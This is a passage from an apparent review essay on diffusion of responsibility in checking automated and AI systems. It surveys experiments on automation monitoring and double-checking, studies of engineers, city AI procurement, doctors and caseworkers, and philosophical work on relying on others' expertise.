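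On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Two-person crews did no better than people alone on either measure. If one student misses about 31% of the events, two students watching independently should both miss only about 10%.

Loafing is one possible reason, but nobody measured how often each student looked at the gauges. The partners also had different jobs. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the copilot watched for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems. The arithmetic may have kept the copilot from helping much, however responsible he felt. Automation bias could also have led both partners to trust the same wrong instruction.

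Telling students they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who learned about the typical errors followed fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training (2.59 against 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

A companion study at NASA tested pilots in two-person crews. Researchers sometimes cite it as further evidence that a second crew member doesn't help, but Skitka notes that it had no comparable group of people working alone. The study therefore shows only that crews make these errors too.

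In Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, 46 people monitored an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. Those who thought a crewmate was also monitoring the process checked it less often and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure.

That comparison was between individuals, so it didn't show whether a pair would do better than one person. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people in the same kind of simulated plant. The automation made 144 decisions about the reaction chambers, and participants had to click on two readings to check each one fully. Half the participants worked alone. The others had a partner at the next workstation, behind a screen. The experimenters told the pairs that only their joint result would count, and that a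 fault found by one partner would count for both.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Together, the two partners covered 125, slightly more than one person alone, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18).

Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing largely cancelled the benefit of the second person, but their figures are also consistent with a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. People working alone checked 78% of the decisions. By the formula above, a pair would keep some advantage as long as each partner checked more than 53%, and partners checked 59%. Over the 48 minutes, however, checking rose slightly among people working alone and fell slightly among those with partners.

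Unlike the money games, this experiment also recorded how people felt. Participants with a partner knew that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, but they didn't report significantly less motivation, or feel significantly less liable for doing it well, than people working alone. The questionnaire was crude, with only four possible answers, and a larger sample might have revealed a difference. Still, the result supports premise 3 but gives little support to the idea that people check less because they feel less responsible. Calculation explains the reduced checking at least as well, because under the rules a second check of the same decision was worth nothing to the pair, just as a second volunteer is worth nothing in a volunteer's dilemma.

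The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment could not measure missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports an experiment that included failures. Participants who expected the experimenters to judge them only as a team made fewer checks, and each found 25% fewer failures, than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

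This is the best laboratory evidence for premise 4, but the loss only matched the gain from having a second person. If two partners miss failures independently, and each finds 25% fewer than they would alone, the loss cancels the gain only when a person working alone finds about 89% of the failures. So either the people working alone were already finding nearly all of them, or the partners tended to miss the same ones.

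Other pairs in the 2018 experiments expected feedback on their individual performance. Members of these pairs checked about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, so together they did better than one person. Manzey and colleagues had also found that the prospect of feedback reduced loafing. This effect is hard to explain if people hold back only because a duplicate check seems wasted, since their partners could still duplicate their work. Expecting feedback gave each person a personal reason to check anyway.

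### Checking one after the other

The engineer, the procurement officer and the caseworker work on the system at different times. The engineer believes that someone will check it later, and the caseworker believes that someone already checked it. Experiments on people who check one after another can test these beliefs separately.

In a 1997 experiment by Jeffrey Conte and Rick Jacobs, which Bertović and Cymek describe, people looked for errors in a document. Those who checked after a highly reliable person spent less time and missed more errors, but those who checked after a less reliable person did not.

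Bertović ran two experiments with people who knew something about inspection, mostly trainees learning to find defects in materials. They examined ultrasonic images of copper parts from canisters for spent nuclear fuel. In the first experiment, 29 people did the task both alone and as the first of two inspectors. Knowing that somebody would check their work made no difference to how many defects they found or how accurately they measured them. But they missed only about one defect in 37 either way, so extra effort could hardly have increased the number they found.

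In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report that another inspector had supposedly written. Telling some of them that he had years of experience made no difference, although Bertović expected it to make them less careful. The report contained 13 deliberate or accidental errors, and most participants judged their own work better than his. Bertović suggests that they worked harder to make up for him, but we can't tell whether they did, because no group worked alone for comparison. She compared their results with the faulty report they started from, which they could have improved by correcting a few mistakes without any extra effort.

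In 2022, Cymek and Dietrich Manzey used the chemical plant setting again, with two people checking product quality in turn while also doing other tasks. When the second person couldn't see the first person's results, neither loafed. When the second person could see those results, and they were highly reliable, the second person checked much less than people working alone and didn't use the time saved to work harder on the other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

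Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether this also happens when people have nothing else to do. Participants searched simulated mammograms (breast X-rays) for the letter E hidden in visual noise, while ignoring the letter F. To see the blurred images clearly, they had to move a sharpening tool over them with the mouse, which let the computer record how much of each image they searched and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E. The frame around the images changed color if participants took too long, but they could keep searching.

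Sixty people completed the first experiment. They all worked separately on the same images, and those who thought they were partners could not see each other's marks. Cymek later combined their results.

First and second inspectors searched as much of each image as people working alone, and for about as long. People working alone found 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%, though these differences could be due to chance. Together, a pair found 71%. That is close to the roughly 73% their individual rates would give if they missed targets independently, so the two inspectors seem to have had little tendency to miss the same targets. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the whole experiment compared with 1.6 for one person.

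In the second experiment, with 57 people, first inspectors knew that their marks would go to a partner. Second inspectors saw marks that were supposedly their partner's but actually came from a script. The script marked every target correctly in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

First inspectors spent an average of 8.9 seconds on each image, second inspectors 7.0, and people working alone 7.6. The difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people working alone. So the experiment didn't establish social loafing, which means making less effort than when working alone. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, perhaps because somebody would see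 their marks.

Second inspectors became more reluctant to mark anything new. They averaged 0.4 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. This reluctance could be useful, but it might also make them slow to report a real fault their partner missed.

In the last quarter, where the second inspectors had no marks to help them, they found 34% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone. The combined results of first and second inspectors reached 67%. But the second inspectors had not seen their supposed partners' real marks, which would have included mistakes and covered fewer than half of the targets, so a real pair might have done better or worse.

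Across these experiments, people who knew that someone would check after them did not slacken. The evidence of slackening comes from people who could see that someone reliable had already checked. This gives more reason to worry about the caseworker, who sees only finished benefit amounts that usually look right, than about the engineer. The comparison with the engineer is limited, though, because the first inspectors had clear instructions to search for faults, whereas nobody in the benefits case told the engineer to check the wage rule against the law.

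### Railways, reactors and hospitals

High-hazard industries place a lot of confidence in two-person checks, but Watson and Sides point out in *Check Mate* that little evidence supports this. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, none of which found that two people detected errors better than one.

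The second person may still have helped in some of the nine. Some research on shared checking, including that of Manzey and colleagues, compared individual members of a pair with people working alone, which can't show the benefit of combining two people's results. Cymek's two later experiments combined the results and found a clear benefit.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyze it, while interruptions made no clear difference. Because the experiment only compared pairs, it doesn't show whether either kind of pair would be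 more accurate than one person.

Independence is hard to maintain. German rules for manual ultrasonic tests on important nuclear reactor parts require separate inspections by the plant owner and an authorized inspector. Bertović explains that the two inspectors often know each other, because the profession is small, and are likely to know the results of earlier inspections. Experts from other industries told her that a supervisor asked to confirm a defect usually looks only at the reporting sheet. The sheet can show a missing entry or an implausible measurement, but not a crack that the first inspector failed to record.

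Nurses face a similar problem when two of them check a drug before giving it to a patient. The second nurse can calculate the dose herself, or the first can show her the answer and ask her to confirm it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, calls confirming a given answer a "primed" check and warns that a completed form doesn't prove the nurses checked independently. It also lists reasons why nurses skip the second check, including interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available. A nurse who skips it for one of these reasons may still feel fully responsible for the patient.

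Studies of hospital errors suggest that double-checking has a small benefit at best. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a reduction of 29%. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. If the second nurse had independently caught 70% of the first nurse's errors, the rate would have dropped to about 0.9.

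*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar figure, with double-checking associated with a 30% lower risk of missed doses. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Most studies in that review didn't define an independent check or measure whether nurses carried it out. A weak result could therefore mean the second check doesn't work or that nurses rarely did it properly.

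Comparisons between hospitals are even harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborns. Some had a second nurse check the preparation of all drugs, while others did this only for high-risk drugs. The odds of reporting at least five errors a year were six times higher in the second group. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked all drugs, so the survey is not strong support for more checking. Units with more dangerous work may have been more likely to introduce checks for high-risk drugs, and careful units may notice and report more of their errors.

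Radiologists have studied with real patients how hiding the first checker's result affects the second checker. In many breast-screening programs, two radiologists read the same X-rays. According to Cymek, some studies found that the second reading detected slightly more cancers, while others found no improvement or a large increase in false alarms. A Dutch study compared second readers who knew the first reader's conclusion with others who didn't. Those who didn't know it were marginally better at detecting cancer but raised slightly more false alarms.

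### When a partner makes people check less

The laboratory results vary less than they first appear to if we separate what each person does from what the pair achieves.

| Experiment | How the partners worked | Did they do less than people alone? | Did the pair beat one person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Together, with other tasks | Not measured | No |
| Cymek and colleagues | Together, with other tasks | Yes | Slightly, but possibly by chance |
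| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, team judged as a whole | Together, with other tasks | Yes | No |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, individual feedback expected | Together, with other tasks | No | Yes |
| Cymek and Manzey, results hidden | In turn, with other tasks | No | Yes |
| Cymek and Manzey, results visible | In turn, with other tasks | Second person only | Yes |
| Cymek, marks hidden | In turn, with no other tasks | No | Yes |
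| Cymek, marks visible | In turn, with no other tasks | Not significantly | Yes |

Workload probably contributes to loafing. In most of the checking experiments that found loafing, people had other tasks, and a busy person has more to gain from leaving a check to her partner. But Conte and Jacobs found loafing among people who had only a document to check, and nobody has tested the same checking task with and without other work. Workload also can't be the whole explanation, because people in the 2022 experiments were equally busy whether or not they could see their partners' results, and only those who could see them loafed.

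Visible results give the second person evidence about her partner. In the experiments with scripted results, that evidence was very favorable, so a person who saw it could reasonably expect to find little by searching again. Bertović's participants could also see their partner's work, but it was full of mistakes, so being told about his experience didn't make them rely on him. In an experiment by Juliane Marold that Bertović describes, people checked more when they heard that their partner might not be making much effort. People's beliefs about a partner's reliability seem to matter more than simply having a partner.

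This gives some support to premise 2, particularly the part about how much value each person sees in checking. It also suggests why a good safety record can be risky. A caseworker who has seen a hundred correct payments has more reason to skip the next check than one who has just found an error, even if the software has since developed a new fault.

In the experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, partners worked at the same time without learning what the other had found, and they loafed. Partners in the 2022 experiment with hidden results worked under similar conditions, but in turn, and did not loaf. The difference in loafing remains unexplained. It may be due to chance, or working beside a partner may make people more aware that their effort is redundant.

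The groups were small, often with about twenty people each, so there is a serious possibility that the results are due to chance. Cymek calculated that her sample was big enough to detect large differences between groups, so she could have missed a moderate amount of loafing. The participants were also mostly young volunteers who worked for about an hour while an experimenter watched. Cymek suspects that loafing could be greater in real workplaces, where people feel less observed. A procurement officer who has approved software for ten years may also have learned which checks nobody will ask about.

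An agency could use these findings without hiring more staff. It could ask two caseworkers to calculate the same sample of benefits from payslips before either sees the software's figures or the other's answer. It could also slip a few cases with known errors into the sample and tell each caseworker afterwards how many she had found. The feedback would give her a reason to look carefully, and the agency could use her results to judge how far to trust a report of "no faults".

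## Engineers, procurement officers and frontline operators at work

Experimenters gave partners in the checking experiments a shared task and told them to look for faults. Premise 5 is that people with different jobs, in different firms, also hold back. Researchers have studied engineers, procurement officers and frontline operators, some in experiments and others only in interviews.

### A named reviewer at Meta

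At Meta, a second engineer has to read each code change before it goes into use. The engineer who wrote the change can ask one person or a whole team to review it. She may pick a team because she doesn't know who understands that part of the code or doesn't mind who reads it. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that changes sent to a team waited longer because each member thought "someone else will probably review this".

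In spring 2023, Meta ran a code review experiment with 12,500 authors. Half continued as before. When an author in the other half assigned a change only to a team, the system also named one reviewer, picked at random from the three people Meta's recommendation program ranked highest. This cut the average time in review by 11.6%.

Time in review includes waiting as well as reading. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.37), so most of the saving probably came from shorter waits. One developer objected that people would neglect their other reviews to deal with those assigned to them by name. Rigby and colleagues found no significant difference in how long reviews took for changes that already had an individual reviewer.

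The experiment measured delay. Meta doesn't ship a change until at least one reviewer has accepted it, so a change assigned to a team still needed somebody to review it. The researchers tracked reading time to make sure that people weren't approving changes without looking at them, but they didn't count the errors that reviewers caught or missed.

It is also unclear why the named reviewers were faster, and nobody asked them how responsible they felt. Perhaps team members had each doubted that they knew the code well enough, and the program found someone who did. An earlier experiment at Meta counts a little against this. Rigby and colleagues gave code authors a recommendation program that was much better at predicting who would do the review, and reviews got no faster. But the code authors could ignore the suggestions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of sending the change to a better-qualified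 person. Or perhaps named reviewers hurry because everyone can see who is delaying the review, as people loaf less when others can identify their work.

Whatever the reason, the people who held back were colleagues with the same kind of job, looking at the same change at the same time, like the forty caseworkers in one office. The engineer who leaves the wage rule to the agency's lawyers is relying on people in another organization, and adding a name to a review request doesn't test that kind of reliance.

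### Engineers and modular software

Many AI products pass through several organizations. A camera system that spots intruders at a power plant may begin as an academic paper, become a free program, and then go to a company that adapts it to the plant's equipment. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who do this kind of work in companies, universities and open-source projects. Under responsible AI guidelines, developers should consider how their systems might harm people, but the interviewees often saw this as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. They agreed that harms happen but nearly always thought someone outside their team should deal with them.

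Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building a large program from self-contained parts. Each module turns certain inputs into certain outputs and hides how it does so. Engineers can use a module without understanding its insides, and can improve their own without consulting everyone who uses it. This makes large projects manageable, because nobody has to keep the whole system in mind. But an engineer who has learned to ignore what happens outside her module may also come to ignore the people it affects. In the benefits case, the wage calculation would be one module, which converts a weekly wage to a monthly one exactly as specified.

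One interviewee had built demonstrations of machine translation out of existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software framework because it came from an open-source project. He didn't think it was his job to deal with biased translations either. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Like the procurement officer, he relied on people both before and after him.

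His reasons fit premise 1, but other interviewees had different ones. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. Another said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. A student building software to detect cancer didn't know how the X-ray machines behind his data worked, so he couldn't judge what the data left out. Learning that nobody else had checked might have worried all three, but it wouldn't have given them the control, time or knowledge they lacked.

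The interviews are also more about harm than faults, and engineers may treat the two differently. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for defense customers worried about flaws in the code because "if anything goes wrong, it looks bad on us". Yet he was glad that program managers dealt with the customers and thought he shouldn't be involved. An engineer like him would probably test whether the wage calculation crashes, but might never check whether it pays the cleaner the right amount.

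Some interviewees did take responsibility for people outside their module, usually after coming into contact with them. One engineer watched the videos a client had supplied for a project on "object tracking". They showed garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realized that the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who looked at the videos. Distance seems to matter here as it did in Milgram's experiments, where fewer people obeyed when the learner was in the same room. Members of another team tried the body scanner they were developing on themselves and talked about how it made them feel.

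Modular work would be safer if faults stayed inside the modules, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity needed to isolate and correct failures. This is compatible with Widder and Nafus's complaint about modular work, because engineers can divide the work into neat parts even though an error in one part spreads through all the others. For example, the wrong monthly wage affects the caseworker, the letters and the cleaner's bank account.

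More recent work also treats the division of labor as a problem but doesn't establish how much it reduces checking. Ruster reviews the literature in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) and lists modularity and the idea of a supply chain together as one of four common barriers to responsible work on AI. The others are the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organizational culture. Another review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), found that studies of industry practice had given supply chains relatively little attention. It adds that each company in a chain often can't see the others' data or draw on what their staff know. An engineer who wants to check an earlier company's work may therefore be unable to.

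The survey by Smith and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much people in product roles check generative AI. About 30% said they tested it for bias or fairness, 25% audited the tools, and 14% did adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Only 17% named unclear expectations, or doubt about the relevance to their role, as a difficulty. That figure might be higher if people were leaving these tests to others because nobody had defined their roles, although someone sure that the job belongs to another team wouldn't choose this answer.

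Company policy better predicted who did the testing. After allowing for company size and industry, respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. That ratio overstates the difference in probability. If 5% of people without a policy did such tests, about 43% of those with one would. The gap is still large, but companies that write policies may also hire more testers and care more about the results. Pay and promotion also matter. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depend heavily on shipping products, which gives people a reason to skip a test even when they know nobody else will do it.

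### What cities check when they buy AI

The procurement officer in the benefits case signed for software he had never tested on real claims. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about how the cities buy AI. The interviews ran from December 2023 to June 2024, when many cities were only starting to write rules for it.

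A formal purchase begins when the city describes what it needs and invites proposals. One procurement specialist, Liz, showed the researchers how ten employees had separately scored the vendors from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The employees then met to choose three vendors for a demonstration. Scoring separately helps keep evaluators from copying one another, but all ten relied on the same documents, which the vendors had written. Cities also generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, so an officer who wanted to run a hundred old cases through the software might have had to buy it first.

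The cities' technical reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing equipment. Reviewers did not typically ask whether the system worked as intended, because people often assume that ordinary software is "programmed correctly". Staff buying one chatbot never discussed with the vendor the risk that it would give residents wrong information. Vendors often did not volunteer such details, and some refused to share them when asked, saying they were proprietary.

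Cities acquired most of their AI without a formal purchase. Employees used free tools or paid for cheap ones with a city purchasing card. Cities also accepted donated systems and joined contracts that other governments had already negotiated. Vendors sometimes added AI features to software a city already used. Adrian, an IT director, said his department often couldn't see low-cost purchases until other departments had made them. His staff couldn't have been leaving these tools for somebody else to check, because they didn't know the tools existed.

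The evidence closest to diffusion of responsibility concerns what happens after a purchase. At least seven of the 19 employees thought vendors should monitor and audit their own systems, but vendors often provided no evaluations once a system was in use. A city that waited for them might therefore have a system that nobody checked. At least four employees had evaluated systems themselves. One, Hana, wanted to know whether her city's gunshot detector was still working. The vendor gave her department no results and no advice on how to test it, so she and her colleagues worked out their own measures.

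Hana's case fits the idea that people check when they learn nobody else is checking. But her department may have been unusually able or willing to do the work. Johnson and colleagues didn't compare staff who trusted the vendor's tests with similar staff who had no vendor to rely on, and no study appears to measure diffusion of responsibility among procurement officers directly. An employee who says that auditing is the vendor's job may also mean that the vendor *should* do it, without believing that the vendor has.

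Other interviewees felt responsible but lacked the means to act on it, so a stronger sense of duty wouldn't have helped them much. A procurement specialist said that she didn't know what the risks of AI were, and that if she couldn't protect the city from them, "then I'm not doing my job". Jennifer, who managed a privacy program, could get performance figures from vendors but couldn't tell whether the figures were good.

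The authority to stop a purchase also made a difference. When a vendor told Rebecca, an IT director, that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she turned the product down. Her city required an AI review before any purchase and let her refuse. In some other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

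*No One to Blame* treats diffusion of responsibility within an organization and between organizations as separate conditions, a distinction that is useful for understanding how cities buy AI. A city can decide which of its own employees must test a system, but it can only bargain with the vendor over what the vendor's staff will do. The researchers recruited most cities through personal contacts, and most of those cities were large. Smaller cities probably have even fewer people who could test a system.

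### What doctors and caseworkers assume

A frontline operator is someone who works with a system's output, such as a caseworker. In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore began using an AI program to sort chest X-rays. If the program labelled an X-ray normal, the doctor could act on it immediately, and a radiologist would report on it by the next day. X-rays labelled abnormal went to a radiologist the same day. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of the clinic's doctors for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*.

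Many of the doctors assumed that the program had gone through rigorous validation and regulatory review. One thought that the institution "would have put in a bit more safeguards" before supporting it. They also relied on the radiologist's later check, and one called the radiologist "a safety net for all of us". As in the benefits case, they believed that someone had already checked the system and that someone would check again later.

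Both beliefs were true. Singapore's regulator had approved the program, the institution had tested it locally, and radiologists still read every X-ray. Trusting earlier checks is reasonable when they were actually done, and most of medicine depends on it. But doctors can't always tell whether they were done. Some had seen the test results at a briefing, while others trusted the program because a government institution backed it, which would have been true even if nobody had tested it.

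A real check can also leave a fair number of errors. In the local tests, 91.3% of the X-rays that the program labelled normal were normal. The program gave that label to 177 X-rays at the clinic over about ten weeks in 2025. If the same rate held, about 15 of them showed an abnormality, and those patients depended on the doctor's own reading or a call from the clinic the next day.

Kuang and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors looked less carefully because a radiologist would look later. The doctors' comments are mixed evidence. One thought it would be unfair to remove the radiologists, because "100 percent of the responsibility" would then fall on the family doctor. But she also said that a tool isn't right just because many people use it, and that she was the one who would have to call the patient back. Doctors who were less sure of their own readings preferred to wait for the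 radiologist's report, which is cautious but leaves the decision to someone else. The interviewer was a family physician and another member of the research team ran the program, so the doctors may have been polite about it.

Other studies of health workers suggest that the assumption is common but not always firm. One person interviewed in Northern Ireland for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (2026) imagined that AI must be tested before it enters healthcare, but added that this assumption probably needed confirming. The 22 professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) trusted AI more when somebody had validated it locally and their institution endorsed it. They were reluctant to use it when legal responsibility was unclear, which suggests that unclear responsibility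 does not always make people careless.

A British study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), found that most participants thought clinicians should have final responsibility for patients, though many wondered how much of it the developers shared. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for bad advice would go to the developers. A doctor who expects to take most of the blame has a good reason to check the advice.

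Child protection provides a clearer record of what operators do. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A program scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026).

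These caseworkers did not defer to the program. They took an interest in very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score differed from their view, they explained it away, for instance by saying the program gave too much weight to a family's history. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

A team that ignores a strange score without checking it limits the damage to that family, but may never find out that the program has a fault and gives the developers no information they could use to fix it. The teams could disagree with the program because they had read the report and formed a view of the family. The benefits caseworker has no view about the right amount until she does the calculation, so she has nothing to compare the software's figure with. Transcripts are a poor guide to what people believe about earlier testing,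 since people seldom say aloud what they take for granted.

Human oversight can be valuable under these conditions. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomized trial in child protection in which workers and an algorithm corrected each other. The algorithm made workers less inclined to investigate Black children, particularly those with low risk scores. The workers prevented some of the extra scrutiny of Hispanic and low-income households that the algorithm would have caused. They could do this without auditing the software because they had information about the families that it lacked. The benefits caseworker would also have information that the software lacks if she looked at the cleaner's payslips.

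### Problems that everyone knows about

Even if several caseworkers notice the low payments, someone still has to tell a manager. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argue in *The voice bystander effect* that when more employees have the same information, each feels less responsible for passing it on.

Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) summarizes three studies of when people speak up about problems. In a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, employees were less willing to speak up about a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. A laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates and a study that gave 440 working adults an imaginary situation at work found the same pattern.

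People might keep quiet about an open secret because they are afraid, or because they think management already knows and doesn't care. The researchers asked participants whether speaking up felt safe and whether it would make a difference, and the result held after they controlled for the answers. In the survey, this adjustment depends on how well the questions measured these beliefs, and people may not admit to fear when their employer is involved. The experiments are better evidence that shared knowledge itself makes people hold back, though the larger one recorded responses to a scenario rather than behavior at work.

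Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when a person's colleagues get on well with their managers, and they report evidence for this. This makes sense if people consider who else will speak. A caseworker whose colleague has lunch with the director every week can reasonably expect the director to hear about the payments. If the director wouldn't listen to any of her colleagues, she would have less reason to leave it to them. As in the volunteer's dilemma, she may feel just as responsible but calculate that someone else will speak.

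This is the most direct evidence that the bystander effect occurs with ordinary office problems. However, the employees already knew about the problem, so the studies don't show that people look less hard for faults that nobody has noticed. The studies also concern whether each employee speaks up, while a manager needs to hear from only one. If an employee who alone knew about a problem would speak up half the time, and ten employees who knew about it each decided independently, each one's chance of speaking up would have to fall below about 7% before the manager became less likely to hear. Their decisions may not be independent, though, since all ten may stay silent if they all believe that the manager already knows.

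### Comparing the three roles

| Role | Strongest evidence | What people did or believed | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Randomized experiment at Meta | Reviews were faster when the system named one person | Missed faults, and reliance on people in other firms |
| Procurement officers | Interviews in seven US cities | Some staff thought evaluation was the vendor's job | Whether they would test more if they couldn't rely on a vendor |
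| Frontline operators | Interviews with doctors, and three studies of speaking up | Doctors relied on earlier and later checks, and employees kept quiet about shared problems | Whether trust in other checks makes operators look less carefully |

The evidence on engineers is the strongest, because Meta assigned authors to the two conditions at random and observed real work, but it shows only that teammates respond sooner when the system names one of them. For operators, the evidence about beliefs and the evidence about behavior come from different people. The doctors in Kuang's study believed there were other checks, but they may still have read every X-ray carefully. The employees in Hussain's study did hold back, but they were not checking anything.

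The evidence is weakest for procurement officers, who are the best test of premise 5. The officer in the benefits case relies on a vendor that has a different job, different information and an interest in the sale. Experiments with students and teammates are of little help in understanding that relationship. Researchers could study it by giving procurement staff the same proposal, telling half of them that caseworkers will run a full trial before launch, and recording how many in each group ask the vendor for its test results. For now, the claim that diffusion of responsibility extends from one firm to another rests mostly on interviews.

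## Other explanations for a missing check

A city employee who says that auditing is the vendor's job may feel less responsible because the vendor could do it. But she may also have good reason to trust the vendor, or no way to audit anything herself. These explanations, and several others, imply different beliefs on the person's part.

| Explanation | What the person believed |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Other people could check this, so it is less up to me. |
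| Reasonable reliance | Someone competent has checked this, and I have good grounds for thinking so. |
| Unassigned duty | Checking this isn't part of my job. (Or she never thought about it.) |
| Structural secrecy | Nothing that has reached me suggests a serious problem. |
| Normalization of deviance | We have seen this problem before, and it is acceptable. |
| Fear or futility | Something may be wrong, but speaking up would hurt me or change nothing. |
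| Lack of time or skill | Somebody should check this, but I can't. |
| Automation bias | The computer is probably right, whatever else I can see. |

Only in the first row do other people weaken anyone's sense of duty.

### The case for relying on others

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that nobody can gather the evidence for everything they believe. Someone who thought for herself about every subject would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig's main example is a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article, and nobody would call that neglect.

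Software also relies on many components made by other people. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites an analysis of popular tools for building AI systems, in which Caffe depended on more than 130 other software libraries and TensorFlow on 97 modules. An engineer who rechecked all of these before using them would not have time to write her own program.

The most serious objection to a psychological account of missing checks is that, if nobody can recheck everything, a person who relies on a competent colleague is acting sensibly. When her belief that the colleague did the check turns out to be false, the fault lies in the arrangement that made it false. In the benefits case, that arrangement would be an acceptance form that the procurement officer could sign without seeing any test results. Urging everyone to feel more responsible would not change the form, and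 might lead conscientious people to spend time rechecking what others had already tested properly.

### Grounds for believing that a check took place

Hardwig's own argument also contains a reply. He says a layperson can rationally accept an expert's view if she has good reason to believe that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. The chain of people relying on one another can be long, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the benefits case, the engineer relied on the agency's lawyers, the officer relied on the vendor, and the caseworker relied on all of them, but nobody had compared any payment with the law.

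A false belief can still be a reasonable one, as Hardwig accepts, so it matters what grounds each of the three had.

The officer had the vendor's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the problem of what reason a hearer has to believe speakers, who can lie or make mistakes. According to Goldman's *Experts* (2001), Tyler Burge holds that we may accept what people tell us unless we have a stronger reason not to. Goldman replies that facts about the speaker can easily supply such a reason. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear a man describing the passing traffic. You may well believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The vendor was in a similar position, because it had tested only whether the program crashed and had never looked at the amounts. The officer could have found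 this out by asking what the tests covered.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that help a non-expert decide whom to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests, and their past record. Interests are often the easiest to discover, and the officer knew that the vendor wanted the sale. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

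Agreement is less valuable than it looks, because people may simply be repeating each other. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Write *V* for the vendor's approval and *O* for the officer's. After both approvals, the odds that the system is sound are

odds before × [P(*V* | sound) / P(*V* | faulty)] × [P(*O* | *V*, sound) / P(*O* | *V*, faulty)]

The last fraction compares how often the officer approves sound and faulty systems that the vendor has already approved. If he signs whatever the vendor approves, the fraction equals 1 and his signature adds no evidence that the system works. The fraction also equals 1 if he rejects one system in five for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

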